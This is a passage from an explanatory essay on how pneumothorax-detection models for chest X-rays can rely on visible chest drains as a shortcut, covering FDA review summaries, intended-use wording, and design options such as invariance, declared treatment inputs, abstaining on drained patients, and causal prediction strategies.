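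The summaries are short, and the manufacturers and the FDA's reviewers may have seen more detailed results. Seah and colleagues had already published figures for undrained patients from a test of Annalise CXR, but the summary for the company's triage product has none.

ClearRead may rely less on drains because of how it was trained. Riverain made the positive examples by digitally inserting artificial pneumothoraces into images that had none, so a drain in the original image would not indicate that the altered image was positive. The company says this pushed the model towards "clinically meaningful structure" and away from spurious information such as age or sex. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the overall AUROC whether it reduced reliance on drains.

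Comparing each product with an earlier one may also help the gap persist. VUNO compared its product with the earlier qXR-PTX-PE, and FDA lists the same six confounders for both products. The qXR-PTX-PE summary gave no result for undrained patients, so VUNO had no published figure to match.

Even less information may be public in the future. In October 2025, a manufacturer of radiology software petitioned the FDA to exempt some products, including triage software, from this kind of review under certain conditions, according to the American College of Radiology. The summaries come from that review, so an exempt product might not have one.

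### Can a manufacturer stretch the intended use?

If intended use decides whether a model may rely on the drain, a manufacturer can choose a broad intended use. Most of these products are for "adult chest X-rays", which include X-rays of patients with drains. A company could fill its test set with treated patients and correctly say that they are part of the intended population.

A triage model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax could also meet the usual performance targets. The Annalise summary, as copied by Innolitics, lists these as an AUROC above 0.95 and a sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Imagine a test in which 80% of the pneumothorax patients have drains. A model with an AUROC of 0.99 for those patients and only 0.80 for the rest would score 0.952 overall, just above the target. If it found 97% of the drained cases and half of the undrained ones, its overall sensitivity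 would be 88%. It would pass despite missing half of the undrained patients, who are the ones triage is supposed to help.

American rules limit how freely a manufacturer can define the intended use, because they tie some of the evidence to it. For example, Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite* (2019) describes a triage product that GE tested on 804 images without human readers. For a later version that helps clinicians detect and locate a pneumothorax, the evidence also included readers. Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* describes a test on 804 images and a study in which ten readers assessed 400 images. The readers' average AUROC improved by 14.5% with the software. But the rules' categories depend on what the software does for the reader, and a manufacturer can satisfy them without separating treated patients from untreated ones.

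The solution is to make treatment part of the use statement. Manufacturers already specify other clinical details. ClearRead is for a pneumothorax of 5 mm or larger, and the older product that Riverain compared it with is for moderate to large ones, as Innolitics records. A statement for triage could be just as specific about treatment:

*For adults in the emergency department who have no chest drain and no known pneumothorax. The software analyses the first chest radiograph of the visit before a radiologist has read it. A flag moves the image up the reading list. The software does not flag images that show a drain.*

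This statement of intended use specifies the patients' stage of treatment, when the software is used, who uses it, what that user already knows, and which decision the software informs. It also covers what happens if the software receives an image of a patient who has already been drained. A test set full of treated patients would not match this use.

A manufacturer could still choose a broader use, such as every adult chest radiograph in a hospital. It should then test enough patients with and without drains to report results separately for each group. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, it would need about 140 undrained pneumothoraces. That is more than two-thirds of the total number of pneumothoraces in the qXR-PTX-PE test, so the requirement would add cost, but not prohibitively.

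A precise statement of intended use won't stop a hospital from connecting the software to all its X-ray machines. But the hospital can at least count how many of the first few hundred flagged images show a drain. If most do, the software is mainly directing radiologists to patients who have already been treated.

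## Should the model ignore the treatment, be told about it, or decline to answer?

A developer who doesn't want software to flag patients because of their drains has four main options. The model can ignore the drain, take it as a declared input, give no output when it detects one, or answer a different question.

Two patients at the invented hospital A show how these options differ. One is the 60-year-old man with emphysema, the morning after his treatment. His lung has fully re-expanded, so the image shows no lung edge, but the drain is still in. The other is a woman just arrived in the emergency department with a small pneumothorax that nobody has noticed. Her image shows the faint line from the earlier examples and no drain.

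An ordinary model that combines the drain and the lung edge gives the man a 63% chance of pneumothorax and the woman 18%. Both figures match hospital A's records from the day of treatment, but they rank the two patients in the wrong order.

| Design | The man (drain, no air) | The woman (small pneumothorax, no drain) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 63% | 18% |
| Ignores the drain | 5% | 36% |
| Takes the drain as a declared input | "No lung edge visible: halves the odds. Drain in place since yesterday." | "Possible lung edge: multiplies the odds by 5. No drain." |
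| Gives no output for drained patients | "Not processed: chest drain" | 18% |
| Answers a different question | "Chance that air remains: 24%" | An estimate of what would happen without treatment, if the data allow one |

### Ignoring the drain

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition of what it means for a model to ignore something. Let Z be the feature that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to the value z and everything else unchanged. A model f is invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′,

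f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

For the drain, this means that the model gives the same output whether or not the tube is in the image, all else equal.

Here Z must mean the tube's appearance, not the treatment. If the man had not been treated, his lung would probably still be partly collapsed, and the image might show its edge. A model that gave the same output whether or not he was treated would have to ignore the air around the lung as well as the tube.

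The invariant model correctly ranks the woman (36%) above the man (5%), but it is less accurate overall. Across all of hospital A's patients, the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.72 and the average squared error rises from 0.047 to 0.078. Among undrained patients, both models have an AUROC of 0.72, so software that only ranks untreated patients would perform equally well with either.

In return, the hospital gets some protection against a change in treatment policy. At hospital B, the correct figures for two such patients would be 14% and 30%. The invariant model gives 5% and 36%, which is much closer than the ordinary model's 63% and 18%.

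Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model for a new setting. But their proof assumes that the feature and the label are linked through a common cause or through the way researchers selected the data. Most drains are there because of the disease itself, so the result doesn't directly apply.

They also show that invariance can discard information that would be useful in every setting. On a chest radiograph, this might include whether the tip of the drain lies in a pocket of air, which depends on both the disease and the drain. In their experiments with product reviews, models trained towards invariance did somewhat worse on data like the training data but better when the correlation changed.

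Ignoring the tube may not be enough, because other signs can also reveal treatment. A drained patient may be lying flat for a portable X-ray or have air trapped under the skin. Kina and Petersen list patient positioning among the shortcuts that earlier studies documented. *Interpleural location of chest drain on ultrasound excludes pneumothorax*, a study of critically ill patients, left out 10 patients because of extensive air under the skin. Pedersen and colleagues found that images showing a device in one dataset also had a letter R in the corner, which could act as a shortcut by itself. A developer could try to make the model ignore all these signs, but that might reduce accuracy further, because air under the skin can be a real sign that air has escaped from the lung.

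Invariance is also hard to check, because nobody has images of the same chest at the same moment with and without a drain. Veitch and colleagues derive a statistical test that works on ordinary data. The model's scores should have the same distribution with and without a drain, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. But *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that a model can pass tests of this kind and still be far from invariant. A good pneumothorax model might also fail the test, because draining shrinks the pocket of air, which could lower treated patients' scores.

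Editing the images is a more direct check. *RadEdit* (2023) describes a method in which the user marks one region to change and another to keep, so the software can alter one feature without disturbing the other. It reports that an earlier editing method changed the position and shape of the lung border, which would invalidate a test for pneumothorax.

### Taking the drain as a declared input

A developer can give the model the patient's treatment status instead of hiding the drain, and have it report separately what the image adds. For the man, the model would report that no lung edge is visible, which halves the odds of a pneumothorax, and that he has had a drain since yesterday. His doctor can combine the image finding with what they already know without counting the drain twice.

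We can isolate the evidence from the rest of the image by dividing out the effect of the drain. Converting the man's 63% to odds and dividing by the odds for all drained patients in hospital A leaves a factor of about 0.5.

Kina and Petersen use the same principle to rescale the scores of drained and undrained patients to a shared rate of disease. If that rate is 10%, the man's 63% becomes 5% and the woman's 18% becomes 36%, the same scores the invariant model gives.

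They trained a model on data in which drains and pneumothorax usually occurred together, then tested the method on CheXpert images. In one test, every patient with a pneumothorax was undrained and every patient without one had a drain, like the woman and the man. The model ranked the patient with the pneumothorax higher only 23% of the time before rescaling and 73% afterwards (AUROC 0.23 and 0.73). In the other test, where the drain pointed to the correct answer, rescaling lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73. The two tests used only 100 images in total, but the results suggest that the model had learned to detect signs of the disease and that the drain was masking them in the final score.

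This method needs the drain status of every new patient, and a mistake can change the score greatly. If the man's record doesn't mention his drain, the software divides by the odds for undrained patients, and his rescaled score is 80% instead of 5%. If the woman's record wrongly lists a drain, her score is below 1% instead of 36%. When the status is missing, the software should report it as unknown rather than assume there is no drain.

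Software could look for the drain on the image instead, but it will also make mistakes. Kina and Petersen's drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They discarded the images it was unsure about, but a hospital would still have to diagnose those patients. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector set to miss as few drains as possible. It had a sensitivity of 100% and an accuracy of 97.1%, so all its errors must have been false detections, the kind of error that would hide the woman's pneumothorax.

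An input that tells the model about the treatment can also reveal the diagnosis. The labelling instructions in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* count a drain as incorrectly placed if the report mentions a pneumothorax on the same side that is at least moderate in size or has grown. A model given this "placement" field would sometimes receive the radiologist's answer. The date of the procedure, the side and the reason for the drain would be safer inputs.

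### Giving no output

A third design withholds its result when it detects a drain, so the man gets no score. The woman still gets the correct 18%, because the model only needs to be accurate for patients without a drain.

Existing products can already decline to analyze an image. SmartChest returns "NOT PROCESSED" for side views and patients outside its age range, according to Innolitics. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool* describes GE's Critical Care Suite, which runs three other algorithms to check that an image is suitable for its pneumothorax detector. A manufacturer could add a check for drains. Graf and colleagues' system for finding missed pneumothoraces effectively does this already, since it never flags a study with a drain.

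When the software has not assessed an image, it should make that clear, because a doctor could mistake a missing flag for a negative result. In triage, withholding a result can also delay a patient. Annalise's triage product never lowers an image's existing priority, according to Innolitics, but an unflagged image still waits longer when others move ahead of it.

This design's main weakness is that it excludes patients whose drains have failed. *Interpleural location of chest drain on ultrasound excludes pneumothorax* found air still present after 26 of 106 drainages (25%). In *Recurrent Pneumothorax*, a 13-year-old boy's pneumothorax came back because his drain had kinked, and it resolved once doctors repositioned the tube. Software that excluded drained patients would have given no warning. The boy's later images, taken over several days, showed the drain with no air, so excluding him on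 those days would have done no harm.

Drains can be misplaced, which is another reason for a model to keep examining an image that shows one. *Detection and position evaluation of chest percutaneous drainage catheter on chest radiographs* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2024) describes software, developed using 1,217 images, that checks a drain's position. In 280 of those images (23%), the drain was badly positioned. The share in routine care could differ, depending on how the researchers chose the images.

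In intensive care, a model that skips patients with chest drains could miss many cases of pneumothorax. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* notes that about half the pneumothorax images in an earlier study of portable radiographs showed drains. Its own models had AUROCs above 0.94, but it excluded patients with drains, so those results don't show how the models would perform on them.

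Withholding all results can also remove useful findings about other conditions. According to its FDA record, SmartChest checks for fluid around the lung as well as pneumothorax, and fluid is a common reason for a drain. Software could withhold only the pneumothorax result and still report any fluid.

### Asking whether air remains

The man's doctors already know he had a pneumothorax, so a model could instead estimate whether any air remains. If developers train and test the model only on patients with drains, it also can't use the drain as a cue.

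In hospital A, 38% of drained patients still had a pneumothorax the next morning. The man's image shows no lung edge, which lowers his chance of still having one to about 24%. His chance falls less if air is harder to see after treatment.

To build this model, a developer needs images of patients with chest drains, with reliable labels for the air present around the lung when each image was taken. If the labels came from reports that mention only the original diagnosis, the model would again learn to use the drain as a shortcut.

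The model would still not show whether doctors can safely remove the drain. Doctors can check this by clamping the drain and taking another radiograph a few hours later. *A National Evaluation of Intercostal Chest Drain Removal Strategies* covers 258 of these clamping trials, 24 of which showed that air was still leaking. Of the 234 patients whose trials showed no leak, 35 (15%) later had another pneumothorax. Even a model that detected air perfectly would therefore miss some patients whose pneumothorax would recur.

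### Asking what would happen without treatment

The woman has no drain yet, so a doctor who learns of her pneumothorax has to decide whether to insert one or just watch her. The doctor wants to know how likely the pneumothorax is to get worse without treatment. Past records are difficult to use for this prediction because many similar patients received drains.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, describe four ways for a prediction model to handle treatment that starts after the prediction. (Treatment that has already started can be an ordinary input, as in the declared-input design.) They illustrate the choices using 2,045 patients starting dialysis in the Netherlands, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. The last column shows the estimated ten-year risks for a 50-year-old on the most common type of dialysis, haemodialysis.

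| Strategy | What it would estimate for the woman | Follow-up data it needs | Dialysis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Her chance of getting worse, whether or not she gets a drain | Outcomes for everyone, including after treatment | 43% die |
| Composite | Her chance of getting worse or getting a drain | Outcomes until the patient gets worse or gets a drain | 95% die or receive a transplant |
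| While untreated | Her chance of getting worse before any drain | Outcomes until the patient gets worse or gets a drain | 34% die before a transplant |
| Hypothetical | Her chance of getting worse if nobody ever inserted a drain | Outcomes at least until treatment, plus the reasons for treating, including changes after the prediction | 59–62% would die without any transplants |

The four estimates differ widely because they are answers to different questions. The range in the last row comes from four ways of estimating the same risk. All the figures are illustrative, since the model predicted death from only age and type of dialysis.

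The first three strategies need fewer assumptions, but their predictions hold only where doctors treat patients much as they did in the original data. They are also unsuitable for deciding whether to treat. Suppose doctors have always drained pneumothoraces like the woman's quickly, so few such patients got worse. A model that ignored later treatment would predict a low risk for her, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that she didn't need a drain. *From algorithms to action* (2024) makes the general point that ordinary outcome models assume doctors will keep making the decisions they made in the past.

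The hypothetical strategy is the one that suits her doctor's decision, but nobody can observe how treated patients would have done without treatment, so researchers have to estimate it from untreated patients. The estimate requires records of everything that affected both the decision to treat and the patient's outlook. A doctor may have inserted a drain because a patient looked exhausted, for example, without recording the exhaustion. Some patients of each kind must also have gone untreated, which is almost certainly not the case for tension pneumothorax, because doctors treat it immediately.

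Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, discuss using estimates of a treatment's effect from outside sources, such as clinical trials, to correct a model for patients who started treatment after the prediction. They consider this approach practical and promising. A trial comparing drains with observation for small pneumothoraces could supply such an estimate, though only for patients like those in the trial.

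Running an ordinary model with and without the drain is not a substitute. If someone digitally removed the tube from the man's image, the ordinary model's score would fall from 63% to 2%, but that doesn't mean pulling out his drain would reduce his risk. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* explains that comparing predictions with and without treatment measures the treatment's effect only if further causal assumptions hold.

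Some useful predictions don't need those assumptions. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) call it an overstatement to claim that non-causal prediction models may be futile or even harmful. They argue that a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, whether or not its inputs cause that outcome. Their argument applies well to the man, because a CT scan could show whether he still has air around his lung.
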